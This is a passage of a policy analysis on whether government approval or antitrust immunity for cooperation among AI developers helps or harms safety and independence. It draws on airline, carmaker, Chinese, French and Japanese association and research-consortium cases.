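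Congress had limited the harm to Americans by exempting only exports, but companies tested that limit. In 1968 the US Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover foreign sales the US government had paid for as aid, since American taxpayers bore the cost. An AI exemption would need similar policing, because a company can describe almost any delay to a model as a safety measure.

### Airlines with and without immunity

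Airlines offer a closer comparison, because similar agreements have existed with and without approval. The US Department of Transportation can exempt an alliance between American and foreign airlines from antitrust law. If the alliance would substantially reduce competition, the Department must refuse unless the alliance meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits that a less restrictive arrangement could not. Members of some approved alliances coordinate flights and share revenue so closely that they don't mind which member's plane a passenger takes.

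American Airlines and JetBlue copied this model within the United States in their Northeast Alliance, but without immunity. The DOJ, six states and the District of Columbia sued in 2021. In 2023 a court found that the alliance had ended all competition between the two airlines in the region and ordered them to dissolve it. The DOJ's Kallay (2025) called the alliance a de facto merger in a November speech, *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*.

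Delta and Aeromexico did have immunity for their alliance on routes between the United States and Mexico. The Department of Transportation approved it in 2016 despite concerns about competition at Mexico City's airport, and required the airlines to give up some take-off and landing slots there. In September 2025 it ordered an end to the approval because it found that the Mexican government was still distorting the market. The DOJ supported the decision and argued that regulators should interpret immunity narrowly. The case was still in court when Kallay spoke.

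The airlines with approval therefore kept that approval for more than eight years, while those without it faced a lawsuit almost at once. This doesn't prove the approved alliance did more harm, since international alliances can connect routes that neither airline could serve alone. But immunity stopped the DOJ from suing over the Delta alliance in the ordinary way, so it had to argue its case to another department. The regulator eventually acted, largely because of a problem it had known about from the beginning.

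### Two carmaker agreements that nobody approved

Unapproved cooperation can also hold back safety. In 1955 the main US carmakers agreed, through their trade association, to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. Sharing may have spread good ideas, but a company that invented a better device would gain no lead over its rivals. The DOJ later alleged that the companies had also agreed not to fit new devices until every company was ready. It said they had told California that exhaust controls would not be ready until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them to the 1966 models.

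California tested that claim in 1964 when it approved exhaust devices from four independent manufacturers, which triggered a legal requirement for the 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the deadline with their own technology. Los Angeles County officials, suspicious of the industry's slow progress, asked the federal government to investigate. A grand jury examined the evidence, and the DOJ sued in January 1969. The companies denied wrongdoing but settled that year through a court-enforceable consent decree that barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls.

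The German case began with ordinary technical meetings, where Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they also exchanged sensitive information and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. A larger tank would have let a car use more fluid and clean its exhaust better than the law required. The European Commission found that the companies had agreed not to compete to exceed the legal standard, although the technology to do so was available.

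The Commission learned of the agreement from Daimler, which escaped a fine of about €727 million by reporting it. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. It reduced the fines partly because it had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and joint work on dosing software.

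Prior approval would probably have missed the harmful part of both agreements. Carmakers applying for permission would have described the shared patents or the filler neck, which officials might well have approved, but would have had no reason to mention a plan to delay devices or keep tanks small. The Commission's experience with notification before 2004 supports this, because companies almost never notified it of their most serious restrictions.

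Approval might even have delayed discovery. Daimler reported the agreement because it feared a fine, and a company has less reason to confess if it thinks it had official permission for what it did. If the American carmakers had had permission for their patent pool, they could have cited it when Los Angeles officials first complained. An authority that kept asking why no company was moving faster might have done better. But it would have needed to know what was technically possible, as California did once it had tested independent devices.

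AI developers could repeat the carmakers' conduct without discussing the pace of model development. If several laboratories adopted a common safeguard and privately agreed that none would release a better one first, they would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. This would reduce safety, though to outsiders it would look like cooperation to improve it.

### What separates the better approvals from the worse

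A narrow permission is easier to police than one with a broad aim, such as "fair competition" or "stabilising" a market. Officials could authorise AI developers to exchange specified technical data but not release dates, and state that every member remains free to adopt stronger safeguards sooner. Singh suggests similar limits for Project Glasswing. Under these, members would use Anthropic's model only to secure their systems, not to improve their products, and their shared practices should not become an industry standard that keeps others out.

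The officials who attend meetings should have no stake in the programme's success. Arnott's committees worked alongside officials who wanted higher prices as much as the companies did. Agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act reduce this danger by having competition enforcers monitor the meetings. An AI safety agency that sponsored a pause would want to show that the pause was working, so it would be better for a competition lawyer from another agency to attend.

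Published records help outsiders find abuses, as the two academics did when they studied old Nasdaq quotes. Economists could examine the cement makers because plant records survived. But the New Deal's price filings show that some disclosures help companies collude. Developers could publish their agreement, the minutes of their meetings and the date each safeguard became available, but share their plans for future models only with officials.

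When an exemption has an expiry date, companies that want to renew it must justify it again using evidence of what they did with it. Delta and Aeromexico had to defend their alliance when they filed a new application. A date alone is not enough, because the oil companies continued their scheme after the law had expired and, on Alexander's evidence, collusion may have become easier even in industries that stopped. Officials would need to check that joint work had ended and monitor how the companies competed for some time afterwards.

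Independent review matters most when the approving authority would have to admit its own mistake. A reviewer could ask small developers and independent safety companies whether a better safeguard was ready, as California effectively did by testing devices from outside the car industry. Customers could also still be allowed to sue if they claim that developers went beyond their permission. Developers would then still face some of the legal risk that led them to seek approval, but only for conduct that officials had not authorised.

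## What approval does to an association's independence

An industry body that reviews safety sometimes has to say things its members or the government would rather not hear. If the government decides whether the body may exist, the body may start work without the freedom to say them.

Supporters of prior approval expect it to let the state stop several bodies from setting conflicting rules for one industry, and vouch for the body it approves so that companies and foreign governments know whom to deal with. They also argue that officials who have sponsored an association have a reason to read its findings and turn them into policy. Opponents reply that founders who need an official's consent will choose leaders and aims that the official likes, and will not criticise an authority that can close them down. Both sides may be right, since an association may have access to officials partly because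 it never embarrasses them.

### Associations licensed from above and recognised from below

The political scientist Philippe Schmitter distinguished corporatism from pluralism in *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), and scholars still use his distinction for this problem. Under corporatism, the state recognises or licenses a small number of associations and gives each a monopoly in its field. In exchange, the associations accept some control over whom they choose as leaders and what they demand. Pluralism allows any number of voluntary associations to compete without a special licence.

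Schmitter then divided corporatism by how the monopoly came about. In *state* corporatism, the government creates it by restricting who may organise, as in Salazar's Portugal or fascist Italy. In *societal* corporatism, associations form freely and merge or outgrow their rivals, and the government comes to rely on those that remain, as in Sweden. The two can have similar formal structures, but *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck et al., 2005) says that dictatorships used state-instituted bodies as "transmission belts of a governing party", while the groups in Europe's postwar democracies were more voluntary and largely governed themselves.

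One way to tell a licensed association from one that needs permission to exist is to ask what would happen if the state withdrew its recognition. An association that needs permission to exist would have to close. NERC, the licensed body for the American electricity grid, had worked for decades without a licence and could presumably do so again, though with weaker rules.

### Permission to exist in China

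China's current system dates from 1989 and took its main shape in regulations of 1998. Under "dual management", the founders of an association have to satisfy two authorities:

1. They find a sponsor, usually the ministry or local department responsible for their industry. It examines the proposed association and decides whether to support it. No department has to accept.
2. They apply to the civil affairs authorities, who keep the register. The association needs at least 50 individual members or 30 member organisations, an address, full-time staff and, for a national body, 100,000 yuan in funds.
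3. The registry checks whether an association with the same or similar business already exists in the area. If one does, it can refuse the newcomer as unnecessary.
4. Once the association is running, it reports to both authorities every year, and the sponsor reviews the report first.

A department that sponsored an association became responsible for its conduct and gained little, so it had good reason to refuse. Some groups registered as companies instead, or operated without registering. The limit on rival associations prevents duplication, as supporters of approval want, but it also stops members who think their association is too close to the ministry from leaving to found another.

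Local governments experimented with looser rules. In the 2000s, Shenzhen let business associations register directly with the civil affairs authorities, without a sponsor. Guangdong province extended this to most kinds of association in 2012 and allowed more than one association per industry. In 2013 the national government announced direct registration for four categories, including industry associations, though later guidance applied it more narrowly. An association that registers directly doesn't need a sponsor's approval, but the civil affairs authorities can still refuse to register it.

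### Decoupling

In July 2015 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, began to separate existing associations from the departments that ran them. Many associations shared offices, staff and money with their department, and some used its authority to make companies join and pay fees. The "decoupling" plan separated the associations' organisation, functions, finances and personnel from the departments, and serving officials had to give up their posts in associations. The plan also moved responsibility for the associations' Party branches from the departments to Party committees.

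After three rounds of trials with national associations, the government extended the reform to the rest in 2019. By its own count, about 68,000 national and local associations had decoupled by the end of 2020. But officials still consider the work unfinished. Caixin Global's *China's Industry Groups Must Serve the Market* (2026) reports that the Party and the State Council have again instructed associations to serve the market and separate from government, an aim of reforms since 2007. China had more than 100,000 such associations at the end of 2024, about 800 of them national.

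The semiconductor industry shows how close the ties can remain a decade after decoupling began. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as the lead coordinator of more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

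### What happened to innovation

In *Does the decoupling of industry associations from administrative authorities promote enterprise innovation?*, Liu, Zhai and Li (2025) used the reform as a natural experiment. They studied pharmaceutical companies using difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms that a reform affected with the change among similar firms that it did not. In an invented example, if affected firms went from 10 patents a year to 14 while the others went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be (14 − 10) − (12 − 10), or two patents a year. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

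Liu and colleagues found that decoupling increased innovation, partly because firms shared information and spread knowledge. This suggests that ministries had been making their associations less useful. But China also began to overhaul its approval of new drugs in August 2015, a month after decoupling started, so the finding depends on how well the comparison firms account for that change. Other industries may have responded differently to decoupling.

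Associations under close supervision may also have helped firms somewhat. *Industrial Associations and Business Innovation* covers 1998 to 2013, when dual management was the norm, and matches the founding dates of city-level associations with company and patent records. It estimates a 1.5 per cent gain in innovation after an association's founding. Cities may have founded associations where an industry was already doing well, although the method is meant to allow for this.

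*The bright and dark sides of institutional intermediaries*, a study of small Chinese firms, describes how an association can give a small firm information and legitimacy, which help it get government support. But working closely with the association can also invite political intervention in the firm's affairs. An AI start-up might likewise gain a government testing contract through its association, and then have officials intervene in what it chooses to test.

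None of these studies measures independence directly. A company may file more patents after its association leaves a ministry's offices even if the association still defers to the ministry as much as before. A better test would compare what associations wrote about draft regulations, and how often they opposed them, before and after decoupling.

### The AI Industry Alliance

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the ministry, provides the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general. Government staff organise the meetings, so company representatives do not have to seek out the government's views.

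This closeness has given the alliance influence. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline, which became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Supporters of approval can cite this as a clear case of an association's findings reaching policy. But CAICT officials led those working groups, so the ministry may have been using the alliance to try out rules it already had in mind.

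In December 2024, 17 companies signed the alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which CAICT had drafted. The signatories included DeepSeek and, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) records, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose the limits of their models and do safety research.

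In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under each of the six headings, and by January 2026 signatories had risen to 22, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. The companies described their own work, so the disclosures are better evidence of which measures they wanted to publicise than of how well those measures work. But most voluntary codes do not produce even self-reported disclosures within seven months.

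Cooperation between the companies themselves has been slower. CAICT writes that China's AI industry has no mechanism for sharing information on risks. Details of flaws, incidents and defences are scattered among companies, and most struggle to learn from others when something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, which did not need a ministry's permission, had a signed agreement on sharing this kind of information by March 2025. State sponsorship evidently did not produce a sharing channel sooner in China, even though the sponsor could have told companies which exchanges were acceptable.

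China's rules on reporting security flaws may also help explain the gap. Since 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Companies used to reporting flaws to the ministry may see less need to tell competitors, whatever the status of their association.

CAICT is a ministry's own think tank, and in its report it criticises AI models and companies more readily than Chinese policy. It found that language models in its tests invented facts in more than 10 per cent of their answers, and it acknowledges that companies do not fully follow the rules on labelling AI-generated content. It attributes this to a lack of cheap and effective tools in the industry, without considering whether the regulators' rules are workable. In its survey of Chinese policy, CAICT lists the government's measures without faulting any of them,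 but it describes California's law on frontier AI as a weakened version of a bill the governor had vetoed.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. The summit's official list of side events called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, the name several countries use for their government bodies on AI risk. CnAISDA describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with such institutes abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

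CnAISDA's Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate than "association". It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and CCID. Singer and colleagues found that it had no separate staff, research teams or budget in mid-2025, and its website was only in English. AI companies are not its core members, so it is more a group of experts and state-linked institutes than an industry association.

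Outsiders don't know exactly who authorised it. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced it, said it had government support. Singer and colleagues suggest that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, may have sponsored it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from the commission later confirmed the government's backing.

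CnAISDA's formation is poor evidence that approval prevents duplication. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's AI safety institute, and some put up websites claiming to represent one. The government avoided choosing between them by including many of the leading institutions in a network. This averted conflict among them but left responsibilities unclear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) counts CnAISDA among at least nine Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

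State backing was more useful for giving CnAISDA credibility abroad. Foreign institutes now have a Chinese counterpart to approach, and Turing Award winners from several countries joined the association's meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. But a government's endorsement can deter foreign partners. The United States placed one member, the Beijing academy, on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which makes American researchers cautious about technical work with it.

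Official sponsorship has not stopped experts in the network from warning that AI is dangerous. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Its members have also tested models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published an assessment of frontier risks that covered Chinese and foreign models. It is less clear whether these experts could say publicly that a Chinese ministry was making AI more dangerous, and their published work gives little sign that they have tried.

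### How the Chinese commitments compare with Seoul

Seven months before the AIIA's commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the signatories' promises to identify and manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods. In July 2025 members of CnAISDA launched a slightly expanded version of the AIIA's commitments, which Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English.

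| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | CnAISDA framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | CAICT, through the alliance | Member institutions, led by CAICT |
| Participants | 16 companies at first, 20 by September 2025 | 17 companies at first, 22 by January 2026 | Institutions launched it; CAICT is to apply it with the companies that signed in 2024 |
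| Risk limits | Each company sets thresholds and says what it will do if a model crosses them | No red lines; more detail on data and infrastructure | Each company sets "realistic" baselines; more on misuse and international cooperation |
| Disclosure | A published safety framework | Companies' accounts of their measures | Public disclosure of measures, capabilities and limitations |

The main difference is that companies promise in the Seoul text not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep a severe risk below its threshold, while none of the seven Chinese commitments in the 2025 framework contains such a promise. Singer suggests that Beijing might have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI. If so, the alliance's text followed its sponsor's economic priorities.

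But two governments organised the Seoul text, so it did not come from an independent association either. It is stricter because those governments wanted companies to set thresholds. State involvement can therefore make commitments tougher or weaker, depending on what officials want at the time, and an independent body would matter most when those officials changed their minds.

Companies outside China have not kept the Seoul commitments consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates some signatories' safety frameworks as substantially implemented, others as in progress and others as unclear. These ratings rely partly on the companies' own answers. Three Chinese developers had also signed by early 2025, and AI Frontiers judged later that year that none had fulfilled the commitments.

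DeepSeek's absence from the July 2025 framework is probably less of a bad sign than AI Frontiers suggests, because research institutions launched the framework and CAICT described work with the companies as the next step.

### France: from permission to declaration

France required permission for much longer than China has. After abolishing the guilds, the revolutionary assembly passed the Le Chapelier law in June 1791. It forbade people of the same trade to elect officers, keep records or take decisions about their "supposed common interests". The revolutionaries thought no private body should stand between the citizen and the state.

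Napoleon's Penal Code of 1810 replaced a general suspicion of associations with a system of permits. Under article 291, any association of more than 20 people that met regularly needed the government's agreement, which could come with any conditions the government liked. Officials tolerated many groups that had no permit. By mid-century, employers' associations met fairly openly in Paris, while workers' associations were more likely to face the police. A tolerated association was still illegal, and its members knew the authorities could act if it caused trouble.

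Parliament dropped the permit requirement in two steps. The law of 21 March 1884 repealed the Le Chapelier law and let people in the same or related occupations form a trade union or employers' association without permission. They only had to deposit their rules and the names of their officers at the town hall. The law of 1 July 1901 extended this freedom to associations in general and repealed article 291, though religious orders still needed authorisation. An association could now form without telling the state, but had to declare itself if it wanted to own property or go to court.

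In 1970 the government treated the declaration of an association as a request for a permit. It had banned a Maoist group, and Simone de Beauvoir and others tried to declare an association to support the group's newspaper, *La Cause du peuple*. On the interior minister's instructions, the Paris police prefect refused to issue the receipt that completes a declaration. A court ruled that he had no power to refuse, so the government had Parliament pass a bill allowing a judge to examine suspicious associations in advance.

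The Constitutional Council struck down that part of the bill on 16 July 1971. It held that freedom of association was a constitutional principle, and that neither officials nor a judge could review an association before it formed, even if its purpose looked unlawful. The state could still act against it afterwards. The case supports the argument that requiring permission silences critics, since the government had tried to turn a filing requirement into a veto over an association it disliked. This is relevant to designing a notification rule for AI developers, because an official may be able to block a notice that takes effect only once the official issues a receipt.

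### Japan: permission for legal status

Under Japan's Civil Code of 1896, a non-profit association for the public interest needed permission from the ministry responsible for its field to become a legal person. The 1947 constitution guaranteed freedom of association, so people could meet and organise without permission, but a group without legal status had trouble signing a lease or owning property in its own name. Many trade associations obtained the ministry's permission, as did the research associations that ran joint projects under separate legislation.

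The ministry granted permission at its own discretion and could inspect the association or withdraw permission. Retired officials often took paid posts in the associations their ministry supervised. In *Japan's Dual Civil Society* (2006), the political scientist Robert Pekkanen argued that such rules helped explain why Japan had many small neighbourhood groups but few large, professional organisations that challenged government policy. An organisation with offices and paid experts needed the legal status that small groups could do without.

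Japan replaced the system on 1 December 2008. Any non-profit association can now become a legal person by registering, with no ministry judging its purpose. An association that wants public-interest status, which brings tax advantages, applies to the Cabinet Office or a prefecture. A panel of outside experts advises on the decision. About 24,000 existing bodies had five years to convert. Roughly 9,000 obtained public-interest status, nearly 12,000 became ordinary associations, and most of the others dissolved or merged.

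A large number became ordinary associations, which suggests that many had needed the old permission mainly for legal status. It does not show that they became more willing to criticise ministries. They kept their old members and leaders, and many still wanted the ministry's goodwill.

### What international law covers

The clearest international rule against prior permission is in Convention 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted in 1948. Article 2 gives workers and employers the right to establish organisations of their own choosing "without previous authorisation". The convention also lets these organisations write their own rules and elect their own leaders, and it bars administrative authorities from dissolving or suspending them. A state may require registration, but the ILO's supervisory bodies object if officials have so much discretion that registration amounts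 to prior permission.

The Convention covers organisations that further and defend the interests of workers or employers. That clearly includes an employers' federation that bargains over pay, but probably not an AI developers' association that exchanges information on jailbreaks, because its members take part as makers of a product and not as employers. The Convention would protect a union of AI safety researchers, which might criticise both the companies and the government more freely than a developers' association. France and Japan have ratified the Convention, but China and the United States have not.

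Article 22 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is broader, protecting freedom of association for everyone. It allows only restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for reasons such as public safety. The United States has ratified the Covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. Neither treaty gives competitors a right to agree on prices or release dates.

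### How much is due to the permit?

China is the main case for AI, but it is a poor test of what a permit does by itself, because the state has many other ways to influence companies. Developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the government under rules that resemble licensing, and *AI Safety in China* reports that they had registered 302 by the end of 2024. If an association offended officials, its members could reasonably fear for their products, even if the association had formed without permission. The Party also has branches inside associations and large companies. Abolishing dual management alone would probably not make the AIIA more outspoken.

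Japan provides better evidence because it had free elections, a free press and independent courts throughout the postwar decades in which ministries controlled associations' legal status. If Pekkanen is right, the need for permission weakened organised criticism even there. The size of the effect is uncertain because Japanese politics differs from that of other democracies in other ways, including the long rule of one party. The French cases suggest that governments will use a permit against opponents when they can, but they mostly concern political groups and unions, which had less money and fewer allies in government than an association of AI companies would have.

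An association that needs no government permit is not necessarily an independent critic of its own industry. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies fund it and do not want it to embarrass them. It can more easily criticise a government's policy than say that one of its members released a model too early. Outside inspectors are therefore needed about as much whether or not associations require a permit.

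The harm from losing independence from government also depends on the association's task. A ministry-approved channel works well for engineers exchanging details of jailbreaks, because they have no need to dispute policy. The harm is greater when an association sets safety standards, because it might have to tell officials that the government's own plans for AI are unsafe. It is greatest for a pacing agreement, because a government that wants faster development could refuse permission to any association that proposed one.

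A state that wants to choose an official partner could separate registration from approval, as Japan does now. Developers could freely register an association, including a rival to an existing one, and only an association that wanted an official role would apply for approval, preferably to someone other than the ministry it advises. An association that was refused approval would not have that role, but it could keep publishing its findings.

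## What approved research consortia did for innovation

An association that loses some independence by seeking official approval may still be worth joining if its members discover more together than they would alone. Governments in Japan and the United States have supported research consortia, in which companies pool money and staff for a joint project, largely in the hope that the companies would discover more this way. The government's role differed across the three best-documented arrangements.

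| Arrangement | What the state decided | What members gained |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese research associations, from 1961 | A minister approved each association | Legal status, tax benefits and access to subsidies |
| US research ventures, from 1984 | Nothing; the companies only notify | Limits on antitrust damages |
| Sematech, a US chip consortium, from 1987 | Congress agreed to pay about half the budget | Federal money, on top of the benefits of notifying |

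### Japan's research associations

In the early 1960s Japan was opening its markets and had to phase out research subsidies to individual companies. A 1961 law let mining and manufacturing companies form non-profit research associations instead, following a model Britain had introduced in 1917. Sakakibara explains in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that members could write off research equipment quickly and pay less property tax on it. A company that wanted a large research subsidy generally had to join a consortium. She counts 1,171 companies in 237 government-sponsored consortia between 1959 and 1992, including some consortia that used other legal forms.

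Japan required approval for the association's legal form, and in practice for the money, but not for the cooperation. Companies could also do research together privately, and they often kept it quiet so that rivals would not learn which technologies interested them.

The best-known association worked on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting many more circuits on a chip. It was formed and run as follows:

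1. Five computer makers, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, agreed on a four-year programme with the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. They feared that IBM's next computers would leave them behind.
2. The founders drew up the association's rules and research plan and applied to the minister. With his approval, the association became a legal person in 1976.
3. About 100 researchers from the companies and a government laboratory moved into a joint laboratory under a government scientist. They worked on problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer patterns on silicon.
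4. The companies did most of the spending in their own laboratories, where they kept the work closest to their products.
5. The programme ended in 1980, and the companies went back to competing with the chips they had developed from it.

The association spent roughly 70 billion yen, of which the government advanced about 40 per cent. Sakakibara gives a budget of 130 billion yen and a government share of 22 per cent, but for the longer period from 1975 to 1985. Japanese chipmakers led the world market by the mid-1980s, and governments in the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan set up their own consortia. But Japan's chipmakers were investing heavily anyway, so their success does not show how much the association contributed.

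Founders still need a minister's approval. Parliament renamed the law in 2009 and extended it beyond mining and manufacturing. Universities can now join an association, which can become an ordinary company if its research leads to a product.

### Counting patents

The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied the effects of Japanese consortia across many companies. The first of their two studies, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that companies that often took part spent more on research and got more from it. In a later summary, Sakakibara wrote that joining one more project a year raised a company's patents per unit of research spending by 4 to 8 per cent.

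The estimate depends on the method. In the *Supplemental Materials* to the version published in 1998, Branstetter and Sakakibara report results that control for lasting differences between companies and for general changes from year to year. In these results, each additional consortium is associated with about 2.3 per cent more US patents, though the margin of error just includes zero. The effect on research spending disappears.

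Branstetter and Sakakibara's second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), used data on about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patent. The economists then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project. They also counted US patents, because a Japanese company would usually translate and refile only its most promising ideas.

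In the strictest comparison with companies outside the consortium, members gained about 5 per cent in US patents. The timing of the patents also suggests that companies held back discoveries. Members' lead over outsiders shrank as a typical consortium was ending and grew again afterwards. Before 1990, many consortia owned the patents that came directly from joint work, so a member had reason to delay filing until the project was over. An AI safety body that claimed ownership of its members' findings might give them the same incentive to report late.

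### Which consortia did better

Branstetter and Sakakibara also asked which kinds of consortium worked best. They measured how similar two companies' technology was by comparing their patents across fields:

T = (A · B) / √[(A · A)(B · B)]

Here A and B are the two companies' patent counts by field, and the dot means multiplying the counts field by field and adding the results. Suppose one company has three patents in optics and four in chips, while the other has four in optics and three in chips. Then A · B is 24, and A · A and B · B are both 25, so T is 24/25, or 0.96. Companies with no field in common score zero. The average across the consortia was 0.47.

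The measure of competition was the share of a company's product markets in which another member also sold. If a small company's only product competed with one of a conglomerate's, that share might be 100 per cent for the small company but only 1 per cent for the conglomerate.

Economic theory predicts that similar technology and competing products have opposite effects on research within a consortium. Companies with similar technology can use more of one another's discoveries. But if they sell competing products, each expects the others to match any cost saving it makes and force prices down, so together they may choose to do less research.

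Consortia whose members had more similar technology produced more patents, and this held even when Branstetter and Sakakibara compared the same company's performance in different consortia. The evidence on competition was weaker. Close product rivals did worse in several tests, but the effect was not statistically significant in the most demanding one, and in a smaller sample it reversed, though again not significantly.

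Consortia also did better when they concentrated on basic research. Branstetter and Sakakibara based this result on a survey of research managers covering 53 of the consortia, and it held after they allowed for how centralised a project was and how many industries it involved. But the managers were describing projects that were over or nearly over, and they may have remembered the successful ones as more ambitious.

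The size of a consortium's budget made little measurable difference. This may be because choosing suitable members and topics matters more than the amount spent, but Branstetter and Sakakibara had only rough figures for what each company spent.

Sakakibara also surveyed managers about what their companies had gained, and received 398 responses. The managers mostly mentioned training for researchers and greater awareness of research, rather than products they could sell, and did not consider the consortia critical to their companies' competitive position.

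### Why approved projects may look better than they are

A ministry that wants results from its subsidies will invite strong companies and choose promising fields. If the companies then patent more, the ministry may have caused the increase, or it may have picked companies and fields where patenting would have risen anyway. The studies of Chinese associations that separated from their ministries have the same selection problem.

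Branstetter and Sakakibara dealt with this problem by taking account of each company's earlier patents in the same field and comparing members with similar companies that had not joined. Both groups patented more in the chosen fields after a consortium began. The fields may have been growing already, or outsiders may have learned from the consortium's work. Members' estimated lead over outsiders was large at first, but fell to about 5 per cent once the economists allowed for lasting differences between companies and between projects.

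These methods can't remove every difference. A company might join a consortium just as it decides to expand in that field, and would have filed more patents anyway. Members also ran private research alongside joint projects that looked profitable. The economists could not see how much members spent on this private research, so some of the extra patents may have come from extra spending.

An even larger gap, for the question of authorisation, is that these studies compared consortium members with companies that had not joined, rather than with companies cooperating without approval. The 5 per cent therefore combines the effects of cooperation, subsidy and approval. Sakakibara suggests collecting data on purely private projects to measure what government support adds, but companies often do not announce such projects.

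### Notification in the United States

Because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act relies on notification, officials do not choose which ventures go ahead. Companies filed notice of roughly 900 research ventures in the Act's first two decades, and new filings peaked in the mid-1990s. These filings show that companies found the procedure usable, but many of the ventures might have gone ahead without it.

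The closest American counterpart to the Japanese studies examined consortia that the Department of Commerce subsidised through its Advanced Technology Program. Sakakibara reports that she and Branstetter found participation was again associated with more productive research, particularly when members had similar technology. But officials had chosen those projects for funding, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of notification alone.

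Economists have used the filings mainly to look for collusion. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2010), Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland studied a 1993 change in Department of Justice policy that made it easier for the first cartel member who confessed to escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier without altering the benefits of joint research. They estimated that the change cut companies' likelihood of joining a venture by about a third in telecommunications and in computers and semiconductors. This suggests that some companies had joined partly to collude, although telecommunications was also changing rapidly for other reasons.

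Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts found in *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014) that ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make the companies more efficient. When several ventures at once linked direct competitors, the competitors' market shares tended to fall, which the economists interpret as a sign that they were restricting output. If the same few AI developers belonged to separate bodies for testing, standards and threat information, an authority that reviewed each body alone could miss the combined effect.

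### Sematech

Fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech in 1987 because they were losing the market to Japanese competitors. The Department of Defense provided roughly half of its annual budget of about $200 million. More than 200 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, and they worked on better ways to manufacture chips.

Sematech's terms favoured large American companies. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5 per cent. At first, firms that developed equipment with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Sematech dropped that rule in 1991 after outsiders objected.

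Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether membership in Sematech changed how much companies spent on research. Members' spending should rise if Sematech's purpose was to commit them to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to others, and fall if its purpose was to let them share work that each had been doing separately.

By one estimate, Sematech reduced its members' research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. Members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991 and spent $2.2 billion on research. Without Sematech, by this estimate, they would have spent about $300 million more.

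Companies chose whether to join, so the selection problem also applies here. Irwin and Klenow compared 71 companies over 24 years and allowed for each company's usual level of research spending. This accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company that changed its research plans for other reasons when it joined. Their data also covered only six of the 14 members.

#### Less duplication or less effort

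Irwin and Klenow prefer the explanation that members stopped duplicating work. Suppose 14 companies each spend $10 million to test the same machine. Running one test together and sharing the results would save them $130 million, and they would learn just as much if one test is as informative as 14. Members' profits also rose relative to those of other companies, which would fit such a saving. The productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members were still learning as much.

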